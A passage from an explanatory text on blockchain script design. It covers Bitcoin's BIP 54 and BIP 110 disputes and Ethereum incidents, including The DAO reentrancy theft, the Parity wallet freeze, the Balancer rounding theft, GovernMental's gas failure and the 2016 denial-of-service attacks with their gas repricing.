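*Consensus Cleanup* (BIP 54; Poinsot and Corallo, 2024) proposes a limit of 2,500 old-style signature checks per transaction. For each input, a node would count the checks in the spender's script and in the coin's locking script, including any script that the locking script refers to by its hash. This would correct the weakness of the 2010 limit, because the checks would count in the transaction that runs them.

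Each CHECKSIG counts as one. CHECKMULTISIG, which checks several signatures against a list of keys, counts as the number of keys if the script states that number, from 1 to 16, directly before the opcode, and as 20 otherwise. A transaction with a total above 2,500 is invalid.

The node can make this count without running any scripts. The total can be too high, since it includes opcodes in branches that may never run, but it can't be too low, because without loops no CHECKSIG in a script can run twice. The restricted language therefore makes the limit much easier to enforce than it would be on Ethereum.

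Splitting a transaction helps because the work grows with the square of its size. Under BIP 54, F2Pool would have needed three transactions to collect its 5,570 coins. With about 1,857 inputs each, they would have caused

3 × 41 × 1,857² bytes = about 424 MB

of hashing, a third of the original amount. For the worst block, Poinsot and Corallo claim a 40-fold reduction, which would cut the 10 minutes on Poinsot's laptop to 15 seconds. They also expect the preparation to become so expensive that miners could no longer profit from slow blocks.

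They chose 2,500 as the lowest limit that would not affect any reasonable transaction that nodes pass on by default. Nodes already refuse to pass on transactions above a certain size, and even a transaction that uses 15-key scripts for every input reaches that size before it reaches 2,500 signature checks. To reach the new limit first, someone would have to keep repeating a pair of opcodes such as `CHECKSIG DROP`, which only makes the script slower to check. *Make pathological transactions with more than 2500 legacy signature operations non-standard* (2025), a message to the developers' mailing list, reported that no transaction in Bitcoin's history had both exceeded the limit and met today's conditions for being passed on.

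Nakamoto had responded in 2010 by removing suspicious opcodes. In 2019, Matt Corallo proposed a similar fix for slow blocks, which would have disabled several rarely used features of old-style scripts, including CODESEPARATOR. Other developers objected that people might lose their money.

Suppose someone has signed a transaction that nobody can use until 2030, perhaps as part of an inheritance plan, and has destroyed the key. The transaction will move the coins to a new locking script that contains CODESEPARATOR. If Bitcoin disables the opcode in 2027, the new script can never succeed, and without the key nobody can sign a different transaction. Exempting all coins that existed before the change wouldn't help, because the coin with the CODESEPARATOR script won't exist until 2030. Nobody knows whether anyone has made such an arrangement, because people can store a signed transaction privately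 for years before it appears on the blockchain.

The 2019 plan also would not have worked. Soon after finding his worst block, Poinsot realised he could adapt it to comply with the proposed restrictions, as he reported in *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival*. The plan would have put some owners' coins at risk without preventing slow blocks. Limiting the number of checks deals with the cause directly, and owners with too many old coins for one transaction can use several. Poinsot knew of another rule that would have made the worst case seven times faster again, but he did not think the improvement justified the added risk to people's coins.

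BIP 54 does not remove this risk entirely. If someone has signed a transaction with more than 2,500 checks and then destroyed the keys, nobody can split it. But doing that would be very strange, while a script that uses an obscure opcode might have had a sensible purpose.

### Slow blocks on a test network

By February 2026 the BIP 54 rules were in force in Bitcoin Inquisition, a version of Bitcoin Core for testing new rules on Signet, one of Bitcoin's test networks. Poinsot and Anthony Towns decided to demonstrate slow blocks publicly. The developer Jameson Lopp feared that this would teach attackers how to make slow blocks on the main network, and suggested testing in private. Poinsot replied that people needed something they could check themselves before agreeing to a soft fork. Poinsot shared the full details only in a semi-private thread for experts and designed much milder blocks for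 the demonstration.

*Slowish blocks on Signet* (2026), a discussion of a first trial on 27 March, reports that the milder blocks used there took about 4 seconds on a fast machine, and that undisclosed tricks could have made them about 150 times slower. That would be about 600 seconds, which matches the 10 minutes Poinsot measured for his worst block.

Three public runs followed on 8 and 9 April. In each run, Towns mined six slow blocks in a row. The network then replaced them with a longer chain of normal blocks, so that people who join Signet later do not have to check them. Poinsot (2026), in *Consensus Cleanup*, the forum thread for the event, asked participants to post their times. They varied enormously:

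| Machine | Time to check one block |
|---|---|
| laptop with an Intel i9 processor | just under 3 seconds |
| Poinsot's laptop | about 5 seconds |
| virtual machine on a server with an AMD processor | about 22 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer | 74 to 78 seconds |
| old laptop running btcd, an alternative to Bitcoin Core | about 6 minutes |

Accounts of the demonstration that mention only one of these times may each be right for the machine and software used, even though they seem to contradict each other. Even on a single computer, a Mac, some blocks took 3 to 5 seconds and others over 45, and its owner couldn't explain why.

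A developer known as b10c, who monitors Bitcoin's network, connected to about 190 Signet nodes and measured how quickly they responded during the event. *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition* (b10c, 2026) reports that the median node took 19.7 seconds to check a slow block, compared with 0.176 seconds for a normal one. The slowest tenth of the nodes took about 80 seconds or more. These figures cover only nodes that accept incoming connections, which home computers often do not.

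Poinsot's laptop checked each block in only about 5 seconds, but it waited 43 or 44 seconds to receive four of the six blocks in the first run, probably because the nodes it had requested them from were still checking them. A miner with a fast computer could lose time in the same way.

In *BIP-54 demo stream* (2026), b10c describes how the Inquisition node he ran alongside his Bitcoin Core node rejected the slow blocks. Poinsot also tested whether owners could still spend the kind of coins that had made the blocks slow. After the March trial, he spent those coins in several smaller transactions that complied with BIP 54, and nodes checked these much faster.

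BIP 54 was a draft in May 2025, and the main network still did not enforce it at the time of the demonstration, so a miner could have put the same slow transactions into a real block.

### Files in a branch that never runs

In early 2023, users of a project called Ordinals began to put images, text and other files into Taproot scripts. These files are known as inscriptions. A script that contains one looks roughly like this:

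`(key) CHECKSIG 0 IF "ord" 1 "image/png" 0 (data) (data) (data) ENDIF`

The first two instructions check the owner's signature, as in an ordinary payment. The script then pushes 0, which counts as false, so IF makes the node skip to ENDIF without executing anything in between. "ord" marks the start of a file for Ordinals software, "image/png" gives the file's type, and the pieces of data after the second 0 make up the file. Bitcoin nodes don't use this information, but they have to download the whole script to check it, and other software can read the picture from their copies of the block.

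Script's limits barely affect inscriptions. No piece of data may exceed 520 bytes, so the user cuts a 390,000-byte picture into 750 pieces. The 1,000-item stack limit doesn't matter, because the pieces never reach the stack. The 10,000-byte limit on script length would have mattered, but Taproot dropped it. Taproot's designers were right as far as processor time is concerned, because a node hashes the script once, to check that it is the one the coin's owner committed to, and then skips the file. Hashing a megabyte takes less than a hundredth of a second at the speed of Russell's 2015 laptop.

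A megabyte of old-style transaction can thus keep a typical node busy for 20 seconds, as on Signet, or much longer, while a megabyte of inscribed pictures takes almost no time to check. In both cases the script ends and the blockchain grows by a megabyte. BIP 54 does not restrict inscriptions, because they contain no excessive signature checks.

Inscriptions are also cheap for their size. SegWit counts a byte of ordinary transaction data as four units of weight, but a byte of signatures and scripts supplied by the spender as one. A 400,000-byte file therefore uses a tenth of a block's 4,000,000 units. At a low fee of one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin for every four units, it costs 0.001 bitcoin. The miner collects that fee once, and every node that keeps the full blockchain stores the file permanently.

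The weight limit restricts each block to about 4 megabytes, so with about 52,560 blocks a year, the blockchain can't grow by more than about 210 gigabytes annually. Blocks that contain mainly ordinary payments are much smaller than 4 megabytes because more of their bytes count fourfold toward the limit. Inscriptions can fill the rest of that space.

### BIP 110 and the split of August 2026

BIP 110, the Reduced Data Temporary Softfork, would have restricted inscriptions and other stored data for a year. According to Bitcoin Index's *BIP-110 Ignites Bitcoin's Governance War*, it would have forbidden annexes (an optional field with no function yet), large control blocks (the part of a Taproot payment that proves the coin's owner had committed to the script), and the use of IF in some Taproot scripts. Coins created before the rules took effect would have been exempt.

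Supporters regarded Bitcoin as a system for payments and objected to storing other people's pictures. Everyone who runs a full node has to download them, and some people feared having illegal images on their computers. The supporters could fairly say that Taproot scripts seldom need IF. A Taproot coin can commit to several scripts, and the spender reveals only the one they use, so an author can usually write the two branches of an IF as two scripts.

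Opponents replied that inscriptions follow the rules and pay the market price for their space, and that nodes should not filter transactions by purpose. They also doubted that the restrictions would work. A node can't distinguish a 20-byte hash of a key from 20 bytes of a picture, so users who can no longer put data in a skipped branch could disguise it as addresses. That would be worse for nodes. A node can check an inscription and later delete the old block, but it has to keep a record of every unspent coin. Nobody can spend a coin locked to a fake address, so nodes would have to keep those records forever.

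Some opponents also worried that the change could lock up people's money, the same concern that had led developers to reject the 2019 plan. Exempting existing coins does not protect a coin that an already signed transaction has yet to create. The time limit made this less serious than disabling an opcode for good, because most owners would only have had to wait. But if a contract gives one party until a certain date to claim the money and then lets the other party take it, a year's delay could cost the first party that money.

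The supporters had the better argument about whether inscriptions burden people who get nothing in return. But an opcode rule was a poor remedy, because it would have blocked one way of storing data and left others open. It would also have forbidden scripts that use IF for an ordinary purpose.

BIP 110 could take effect early if miners marked 55% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period as supporting it. If they didn't do so by a deadline, nodes enforcing the proposal would start rejecting every block without the mark. Shortly before that deadline, miners were marking only 2.53% of blocks, or about 51 in 2,016.

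The deadline came with block 961,632, on 8 August 2026. A miner found an unmarked version of this block at 19:36 UTC, and most of the network accepted it. b10c (2026) reports in *BIP-110 monitoring stream* that supporters surprised many people by finding a marked version 36 minutes later, which split the chain in two. They added a second block at 21:49. By 11 August they had found no more, and the main chain was over 400 blocks ahead. Ocean, a mining pool, had produced the first block in favour of BIP 110 months earlier. But it lets its members choose what to put in their blocks, and one of them extended the main chain within an hour of the split.

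Bitcoin Index had reported that the restrictions would start at block 965,664, which was 4,032 blocks after the deadline. If so, the supporters' chain stopped long before any node could reject a transaction for containing a picture, and the split was only about whether blocks carried the mark.

The day after the split, Atack (2026) proposed on the developers' mailing list to record BIP 110 as closed. A supporter objected in the thread *BIP 110* (2026) that BIP 110 was active and that an estimated 18,000 nodes supported it. He was still accepting payments on the supporters' chain and expected its blocks to come faster after the next difficulty adjustment, when Bitcoin adjusts the work needed to find a block to match the available computing power.

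He would probably have had to wait around eighteen months for the adjustment, which takes place only once every 2,016 blocks. The split had come at the very start of a new period, and with 2.53% of the computing power, the supporters could expect to find a block about every six and a half hours. The 18,000 nodes could not speed this up, because they could reject blocks but not mine them.

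## The DAO and other losses in contracts that stayed within their gas

Ethereum's most famous loss hardly burdened the nodes, unlike slow blocks and stored pictures. On 17 June 2016, someone took about a third of the money in an investment fund called The DAO and paid the gas for every instruction they used.

The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) was a contract that pooled its investors' ether and let them vote on how to spend it. Fortune (2016) reported that it had raised more than $150 million in May 2016. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the fund held roughly 14% of all ether in existence. Investors could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The attacker found a fault in the function that carried out these splits.

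### Paying first and updating the records afterwards

A much simpler contract can have the same fault. Suppose a contract holds ether for many people and records how much belongs to each. Consensys Diligence's *Stop Using Solidity's transfer() Now* (2019), a post by a company that audits contracts, gives an example of a withdrawal function that works in this order:

1. Look up the caller's balance.
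2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

This works if the caller is a person. But the caller can also be a contract, and sending ether to a contract runs its code, which can call the withdrawal function again before the first call reaches step 3. Calling a contract again before an earlier call has finished updating its records is known as reentrancy.

Say the contract holds 30 ether, 10 from the attacker and 20 from other people. Two rounds go like this:

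| What happens | Ether in the contract | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether the attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker calls the function | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| The first call sends 10 ether, which starts the attacker's code | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The attacker's code calls the function again, which looks up the balance | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The second call sends 10 ether | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The attacker's code stops, and the second call sets the balance to zero | 10 | 0 | 20 |
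| The first call resumes and sets the balance to zero again | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The attacker has withdrawn 20 ether on a deposit of 10, and a third round would have taken the rest. Swapping steps 2 and 3 prevents this, because the second call then reads a balance of zero and sends nothing.

The DAO's split function moved an investor's share to the child DAO, then paid the investor any reward due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. Each reward was only 0.00000002 ether, but paying it ran the attacker's code, which called the split function again before the balance was set to zero. The DAO then moved the full share again.

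About 30 rounds fitted into one transaction. The DAO would then have set the attacker's balance to zero, preventing a repeat, so the attacker moved the tokens that represented the share to a second account before the calls finished. The DAO zeroed an account that was already empty, and the attacker started again with the same tokens.

On 12 June, one of The DAO's creators wrote that a similar framework had this kind of bug but that The DAO was not at risk (WithSecure, 2016). The developers had also prepared a new version that recorded each reward before paying it, but this would not have stopped the theft. The reward would have been zero in the second round, but the contract would still have sent a payment of zero ether, which also runs the recipient's code. The new reward function was safe by itself, and the split function was dangerous only because it called the reward function before updating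 the balance. A reviewer who checked one function at a time could easily have approved both.

Gas did not stop the attacker, because The DAO passed along all the remaining gas with each reward and the attacker only had to buy enough at the start. The Nakamoto Institute's *Ethereum is Doomed*, a hostile account of Ethereum's design, treats running out of gas as only a complication and the call to another contract halfway through a function as the basic problem.

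### How Ethereum moved the money back

Fortune quoted an open letter, supposedly from the attacker, that put the amount taken at 3,641,694 ether, then worth about $53 million. The writer claimed to have studied the code and found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with additional ether. On this view, there was no theft because The DAO had worked as coded.

Two days after the attack, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, in effect replied to this argument in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016). He defined theft and loss in contracts as differences between what the code does and what people intended. If people had intended what the code did, a theft would be a donation. He thought intentions were too complicated to write down in full, and borrowed an argument from AI safety research that a very capable AI told to pursue a goal would look for the cases its makers had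 failed to exclude. Gas does not address this problem, because an instruction uses the same amount of gas whether or not the investors wanted it to run.

The DAO's rules allowed some time to respond, because the attacker could not withdraw the stolen ether from a child DAO for about 27 days. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth around $100 million, into a child DAO of their own, according to Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog.

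On the day of the attack, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) proposed a soft fork to freeze the money. Nodes would treat any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs as invalid. Eleven days later, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the fork would let people run code without paying for gas.

A rule forbidding transfers out of The DAO would have weakened the protection that gas fees gave nodes, because a node must run a transaction to find out whether it makes such a transfer. If it did, the transaction would have been invalid and could not have gone into a block, so nobody could have collected a fee for it. An attacker could have written a program that computed nearly up to the block gas limit and then tried to move some of The DAO's ether. Miners would have done all the work and earned no fee, and the attacker could have sent as many such transactions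 as they liked.

Ethereum therefore carried out a hard fork on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that the fork moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' funds into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Those who rejected the fork kept using the old chain, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

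*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes the fork as an "irregular state change" in which nodes transferred the ether of every account on a fixed list and all EVM opcodes stayed the same. So anyone could still publish a contract with The DAO's mistake in it.

Investors could then exchange their DAO tokens for ether. The recovery contract takes the tokens before it sends the ether, which is the safe order. It also sends the ether with an instruction that leaves the recipient only 2,300 gas.

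### The gas stipend

When a contract uses CALL to send ether to another contract, the EVM adds a gas stipend of 2,300 to whatever gas the sender passes on. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has two commands for plain payments, `send` and `transfer`, which pass on nothing extra, so the recipient gets exactly 2,300. The DAO had instead used `call.value`, which passes on all the sender's remaining gas.

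*Remediations for EIP-1283 reentrancy bug*, a discussion on an Ethereum developers' forum, explains that the stipend exists so that a contract can always log a payment it receives. Logging uses at least 375 gas, so the stipend of 2,300 is plenty.

The 2,300 gas that `transfer` provided was also too little for a thief to complete a second withdrawal. At the gas rates the developers were discussing, calling the first contract back would use 700 gas and leave at most 1,600. Before 2019, changing a stored value took at least 5,000 gas, according to ChainSecurity, another auditing company. In the example with 30 ether, the second call would run out of gas before it could set the balance to zero, and the EVM would undo everything it had done. After The DAO, security experts therefore recommended `transfer` as a protection against reentrancy.

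Accounts differ on whether anyone planned this protection. Kaufman and Levi (2018), in *EIP-1285*, wrote that the stipend was deliberately small to prevent attacks such as reentrancy. They may be right about the amount, but the stipend itself would be an odd defence, because it is a minimum and a sender can always pass on more gas. The protection comes from `send` and `transfer`, which add nothing to the stipend. The EVM also gives no stipend to a call that sends no ether, which makes sense if the purpose is to log payments.

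Solidity had `send` before the attack on The DAO, although another history, by Consensys Diligence, says that Solidity's developers introduced both commands in response to it. Two days after the attack, Buterin published a list of earlier losses that included King of the Ether, a game in which payments by `send` had failed because the recipients needed more than 2,300 gas.

The same list shows that the defence stops honest recipients as well as thieves. Kaufman and Levi wanted to raise the stipend to 3,500 so that recipients could do more. But a larger stipend would also have given attackers more gas, and the protection worked only while the dangerous operations required more gas than the recipient had. Later changes to the amount of gas that operations required undermined it, and by 2019 Consensys Diligence was advising developers to avoid both commands.

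It recommended updating the balance before sending any money, or adding a lock. A locked function sets a stored value to "true" when it starts and back to "false" when it ends, and refuses any call that arrives in between. The lock protects a contract only if the programmer adds it to every function that needs it.

Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) discussed a 31-line contract that shows how hard it is to guard against reentrancy. Its author wrote it to illustrate the bad habit of sending ether before updating the records, but added a check that the contract held at least as much ether as it owed. An attacker could begin a withdrawal, deposit the same ether again before the withdrawal finished, and move the new credit to a second account. The first call then recorded the money as gone, so the contract held more ether than its records showed. The check allowed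 this, and the attacker could take the surplus.

The post suggested that the EVM should forbid reentrancy by default. If contract A called contract B, neither B nor anything B called could call A until B had finished, unless A had explicitly allowed it. The change would not limit what contracts could do, since those that needed reentrant calls could allow them. It would have stopped the attack on The DAO, because the attacker's code could not have started a second split during the first. Buterin had already considered banning reentrancy outright, but expected that this would confuse programmers in new ways. Ethereum did not adopt a ban, and developers still have to protect each contract against reentrancy.

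### A deleted library and a rounding error

Reentrancy is only one way to lose money within the gas limit. In November 2017 a user made two calls that froze more than half a million ether in wallets written by Parity, an Ethereum software company. These wallets paid out only when several owners approved. Each wallet ran code from a single shared contract, called the library, on its own data.

The library had a setup function that made the caller its owner if it had no owner yet. Each wallet ran this function once, at the start. HackerNoon's *Postmortem* explains that nobody had run it in the library itself, so the library had no owner and for 110 days anyone could have claimed it. A user called devops199 claimed it and then, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of Parity's report, used the owner's power to make the library destroy itself. The wallets still held their ether but no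 longer had the code to send it anywhere.

Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth $162 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*. Early estimates had been as high as $280 million. According to the article, the destruction was accidental, and someone had warned Parity of the danger three months earlier. Several people proposed changes to Ethereum that would release the money, but the community accepted none of them, and MEXC described the ether as still frozen eight years later.

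The Balancer theft of 3 November 2025 involved rounding errors. Balancer is an exchange made of contracts, where users trade against pools of tokens at prices set by a formula. The EVM calculates in whole numbers, so a contract has to round. Rounding 9.9 units down to 9 is an error of about 9%, but rounding off a fraction of a unit from 9.9 billion makes no noticeable difference. An attacker can profit from a small rounding error if they can make the amounts tiny or repeat the trade many times.

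Balancer's contracts scaled amounts up before using them in the formula and scaled the results down afterwards. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) traces the theft to inconsistent rounding between these two operations, which let the attackers distort the price of shares in a pool. The contracts then paid out at the wrong price.

Estimates of the loss vary, partly because they cover different things. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) put it at more than $100 million on nine networks. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, estimated more than $120 million. BlockSec's figure of over $125 million also covers projects that had copied Balancer's code. About $45 million of this was reportedly recovered.

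OpenZeppelin had audited Balancer's code, but only versions that predated the flaw. Programmers of exchange contracts usually round in favour of the exchange over the trader. Trail of Bits concluded that this rule no longer covers every case, and recommended that developers write down the conditions a contract must always meet and test them thoroughly. A ban on reentrancy would not have helped, because the fault was in the arithmetic.

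### GovernMental, a payout too big for a block

A gas limit can also cause a loss. GovernMental was a pyramid scheme that ran on Ethereum in early 2016. People lent it ether, and if twelve hours passed without a new loan, the last lender won a jackpot. When that happened, the jackpot was about 1,100 ether, but the contract could not pay it because of the gas limit.

The payout function also emptied the contract's two lists, one of lenders and one of the amounts they had lent. The code for this, which RChain's *Out of gas when clearing arrays* reproduces, looks harmless:

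`creditorAddresses = new address[](0);`

`creditorAmounts = new uint[](0);`

Each line makes the EVM erase a whole list, one entry at a time. According to HackenProof (2018), the payout needed 5,057,945 gas, but a transaction could use at most 4,712,388. The winner could not solve this by paying more, because no block had room for the transaction.

The lists were not especially long. Erasing a stored value cost at least 5,000 gas on top of the transaction's base charge of 21,000, so the two lists together contained at most about

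(5,057,945 − 21,000) / 5,000 = 1,007 values,

or roughly 500 lenders. The payout was only 7% over the limit, and with about 35 fewer lenders it would have gone through. The contract had worked for weeks and became unusable because it was popular.

Miners could raise the block gas limit gradually, and they eventually raised it enough for a single transaction to empty the lists and pay the winner the jackpot, without any change to the contract's code. Raising the block limit would no longer be enough for a much longer list, because Ethereum now caps each transaction at 16,777,216 gas, whatever the size of the block. Under the 2016 gas schedule, clearing a list of more than about 1,675 lenders would exceed that cap.

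An attacker could also cause such a failure, for example by adding entries to a list until the contract can no longer process it. *MadMax*, a study of this kind of flaw, calls it among the hardest to guard against, because contracts may rarely run out of gas unless someone is attacking them. RChain, a project developing another blockchain, wanted its compiler to reject code like GovernMental's. Buterin had suggested that Solidity's compiler should warn programmers about any function that it could not prove would finish within a safe amount of gas. Buterin's approach is more thorough, but it would also produce warnings about many functions that never cause trouble. The safest course is to avoid the long loop by letting the winner collect the money without emptying the lists.

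### Which of these contracts Script could express

Reentrancy cannot arise in Bitcoin Script because a script cannot call another script or send money. It only returns true or false, and the node moves the coins after the script has finished. A script also keeps no record of balances that could be out of date. Nodes keep the only record, which is whether each coin has been spent, and they reject any attempt to spend a coin twice.

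*Code is Cruel* (Dillinger, 2016), a message sent to a cryptography mailing list a week after the attack on The DAO, connected this to Script's design. Dillinger recalled that Nakamoto had wanted to allow more programmability, but that "Hal Abelson" (probably Hal Finney, an early contributor to Bitcoin) had shown him how attackers could use loops and recursion. By his account, they ended up removing everything that might let a script jump backwards or call code shared by several callers. Dillinger was writing from memory years later and was not certain of it, but his description of the result is accurate.

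Of the four contracts, Script can replace only Parity's, and that one only in part. A Bitcoin owner who wants any two of three people to approve a payment can use this script:

`2 (key A) (key B) (key C) 3 CHECKMULTISIG`

In Bitcoin, every coin carries its own spending conditions or a commitment to them, so there is no shared library for a stranger to claim and delete. The code that checks signatures is part of the nodes' software, and no transaction can remove it. A bug in that software could still endanger everyone's coins, as one did in 2010. Script still cannot limit withdrawals, which Ethereum's designers had complained about.

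The other three contracts could not be written in Bitcoin Script. The DAO needed votes and a shared record of who owned what. GovernMental needed a growing list of lenders. Balancer needed pools that anyone could trade with and a pricing formula that multiplies and divides. Nakamoto disabled Script's MUL and DIV in 2010.

People can still lose money with Script. Take a lock that asks only for a password and checks it with SHA256, another hashing opcode:

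`SHA256 (hash of the password) EQUAL`

The owner has to reveal the password to spend the coin. Anyone who sees the transaction before it enters a block can copy the password into their own transaction, because the script does not require a signature that ties the password to a particular payment. The miner who makes the next block can do this most easily.

Coins can also become stuck. If a faulty wallet program puts an empty item in an ordinary payment script where the 20-byte hash of Bob's key should be, no key will match it and the coins can never move. Script's operation limit can trap coins too, much as the block gas limit trapped the payout in GovernMental. Nodes do not run a locking script when someone creates a coin, so they will accept an old-style one with 202 operations. The script then fails when the owner tries to spend the coin, because the limit is 201. GovernMental's winner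 needed only a larger block, but raising Bitcoin's limit would take a hard fork.

Mistakes like these usually affect only the coins locked with the faulty script. They are also present from the start, so an owner can find them by first testing the script with a small amount. A test like that would not have revealed the problem in GovernMental, because its payout needed more gas with every loan.

One can object that Script deserves little credit for avoiding losses in services it does not offer. Nobody has stolen money from a Bitcoin version of The DAO because nobody could build one. Defenders of restriction can reply that preventing such losses is the reason to leave features out, because nobody can write a faulty shared fund in a language that cannot express shared funds, and nodes do not have to check which funds are sound.

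The reply is convincing for the nodes, but users may still want a fund or an exchange, and if the blockchain cannot provide one, they have to trust a company with their coins. Buterin argued that contracts should offer guarantees that hold even when the people behind them are dishonest, so that newcomers without a reputation can compete. Restricting the language removes that benefit along with the bugs. The multi-signature wallet is a better argument for Script, because Bitcoin offered most of the same service without the part that failed.

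## The 2016 denial-of-service attacks on Ethereum

In September 2016, three months after the theft from The DAO, an unknown attacker began to crash and slow down Ethereum's nodes. The attacks continued into October, and the cleanup lasted until about the beginning of December. People still call them the Shanghai attacks because they started while many of Ethereum's developers were at a conference in Shanghai. According to CoinDesk's *So, Ethereum's Blockchain is Still Under Attack…*, the attacker opened with a transaction containing the message "Go home" in German.

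Like the thief at The DAO, this attacker paid for every unit of gas. But this attack harmed the nodes, and gas is meant to protect their time and memory.

### A crash in one node program

On 18 September, Ethereum nodes running Geth, the most popular node software, ran out of memory and crashed at block 2,283,416. The Ethereum Foundation published a security alert that listed only Geth as affected, and Geth's developers released a new version. In *Geth nodes crashes, memory leak*, a bug report on GitHub, one user suspected that the data in a single transaction had caused the crashes, and the developers confirmed that Geth was leaking memory.

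According to crypto.news' *Overview of Recent Ethereum Attacks; Impact on the Network*, Ethereum's mining power fell by half before the fix. Many miners then switched to Parity, a rival node program. An ordinary bug in one program had caused the crash, and better gas prices would probably not have prevented it. The attacker next targeted a gas price, which was the same in all node programs.

### Fifty thousand disk reads in a block

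The EXTCODESIZE opcode looks up the size of another contract's code. A contract can use it to check whether an address belongs to a contract or a person. In 2016 it cost 20 gas, about as much as seven additions. But an addition uses numbers already in the node's memory, while EXTCODESIZE may require the node to read from disk, which takes far longer.

On 22 September, Wilcke warned miners in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (2016) that someone was running this opcode roughly 50,000 times per block. Buterin reported the same day in *Transaction spam attack* (2016) that nodes could take 20 to 60 seconds to check such a block, and that the network was producing blocks at a third to half of its usual rate. The chain did not split, and no node program stopped completely.

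The calls used

50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 gas,

when a block had room for about 4.7 million. If the disk reads took up nearly all the time, each one took between 0.4 and 1.2 milliseconds. The contracts the attacker chose were also long, about 18 KB each, which Buterin thought made EXTCODESIZE several times slower than other opcodes that read from disk. Reading 18 KB of code 50,000 times comes to 900 MB, less whatever the node already has in memory.

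Buterin recommended two immediate measures. Nodes should use a larger cache, which keeps more data in memory and so reduces disk reads, and miners should lower the block gas limit to 1.5 million, about a third of what it had been. The lower limit would also leave less room for ordinary users' transactions. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, so the most payments a block could hold would fall from 224 to 71.

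He also described a planned change to the mining software that would temporarily halve a miner's target gas limit if a block took more than 5 seconds to process. This would respond directly to processing time, which gas does not. It was possible only because each miner can choose its own target. A rule that made slow blocks invalid would have split the network, since a block that takes 4 seconds on one computer may take 10 on another.

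The attack soon stopped, but others followed. CoinDesk reported on 6 October that the attacker found a new weakness each time the developers of Geth or Parity released an update. Péter Szilágyi, who worked on Geth, said of Ethereum's large and fast-growing database, "We never thought about this attack vector". Geth's latest release at the time added a journal, a running list of changes that lets a node undo a failed call without keeping a full copy of the earlier data. The developers hoped this would remove the root cause of many of the attacks.

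### Nineteen million empty accounts

In October the attacker began to fill the state, the set of accounts and other records that every node must keep. The attacker used SUICIDE (since renamed SELFDESTRUCT), an opcode that deletes a contract and sends its remaining ether to a specified address. If no account existed at that address, the nodes created one, even when there was no ether to send.

Ethereum's designers knew that new accounts burden the nodes, so a CALL that created one carried an extra charge of 25,000 gas. SUICIDE could also create an account, but it cost no gas. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how the attacker created contracts whose setup code ran SUICIDE in a loop, sending no ether to one unused address after another.

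The most detailed figures come from a caption on OpenSea, an online marketplace, for a digital collectible about the attack. It describes one transaction that created more than 8,000 accounts for 770,000 gas, or less than 100 gas each. All of that gas was charged for the other instructions involved. At 25,000 gas each, the same amount would have covered 30 accounts.

Chen and colleagues put the total at about 19 million accounts, while the OpenSea caption gives about 20 million. According to the caption, around 770,000 accounts remained after the clean-up, so about 96% of all accounts had been empty ones made by the attacker. Nodes could no longer keep the state in memory and had to read more of it from disk, which slowed the processing of all transactions. Week in Ethereum News (2016) reported that thousands of transactions were waiting at one point.

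On 13 October, in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, Swende (2016) asked miners to lower the gas limit again, to 500,000, which left room for 23 simple payments in a block. He also announced two hard forks, the first to correct the gas costs and the second to remove the empty accounts.

### What the attacker paid

All the estimates of the attacker's spending are low. Hudson Jameson, a consultant at the Ethereum Foundation, told CoinDesk in early October that the attacker had spent over $3,000 on gas so far. The OpenSea caption puts the empty accounts at less than $10,000, but its other figures point to a much smaller sum. It gives an average of 95 gas per account, an initial gas price of 20 billionths of an ether and an exchange rate of about $12, so 19 million accounts would have cost

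19,000,000 × 95 = 1.8 billion gas, or about 36 ether, or $430.

The attacker may have raised the gas price later. Seberino, in *Ethereum / Classic Denial Of Service Attacks & The Estonian Cyberwar*, speaks of thousands of dollars over several weeks, which seems about right for the whole campaign. (Ethereum Classic, the chain that had rejected the DAO fork, eventually suffered similar attacks.)

At the proper charge of 25,000 gas, the accounts would have required 475 billion gas, or $114,000 at the same gas price. A determined attacker might have found the money but not the block space, because 475 billion gas would fill about 317,000 blocks of 1.5 million gas each. The actual attack needed the equivalent of only 1,200 full blocks. The block gas limit protects the state only if creating each account uses enough gas.

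### The new prices

The first hard fork took effect on 18 October, at block 2,463,000. It applied *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016), which raised the prices of the opcodes that read or change accounts:

| Opcode | What it does | Gas before | Gas after | Uses per million gas, before | Uses per million gas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | looks up the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 50,000 | 1,428 |
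| BALANCE | looks up an account's ether | 20 | 400 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| SLOAD | reads a value the contract has stored | 50 | 200 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| CALL | runs another contract | 40 | 700 | 25,000 | 1,428 |
| SUICIDE, creating an account | deletes the contract and sends its ether to a new account | 0 | 30,000 | no limit | 33 |

(The last two columns leave out the other instructions a program would need.)

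Buterin derived the new prices from the amount of data a block could make a node read, with a target of about 8 MB. He also counted the hashes needed to prove that the data belonged to the state, and estimated 500 bytes for a stored value and 1,000 bytes for an account, which is why BALANCE costs twice as much as SLOAD. EXTCODESIZE and CALL also load a contract's code, so he added a flat 300 gas to the 400 for reading an account, for a total of 700. He recommended a gas limit of 5.5 million so that a block could still hold as many ordinary transactions as before.

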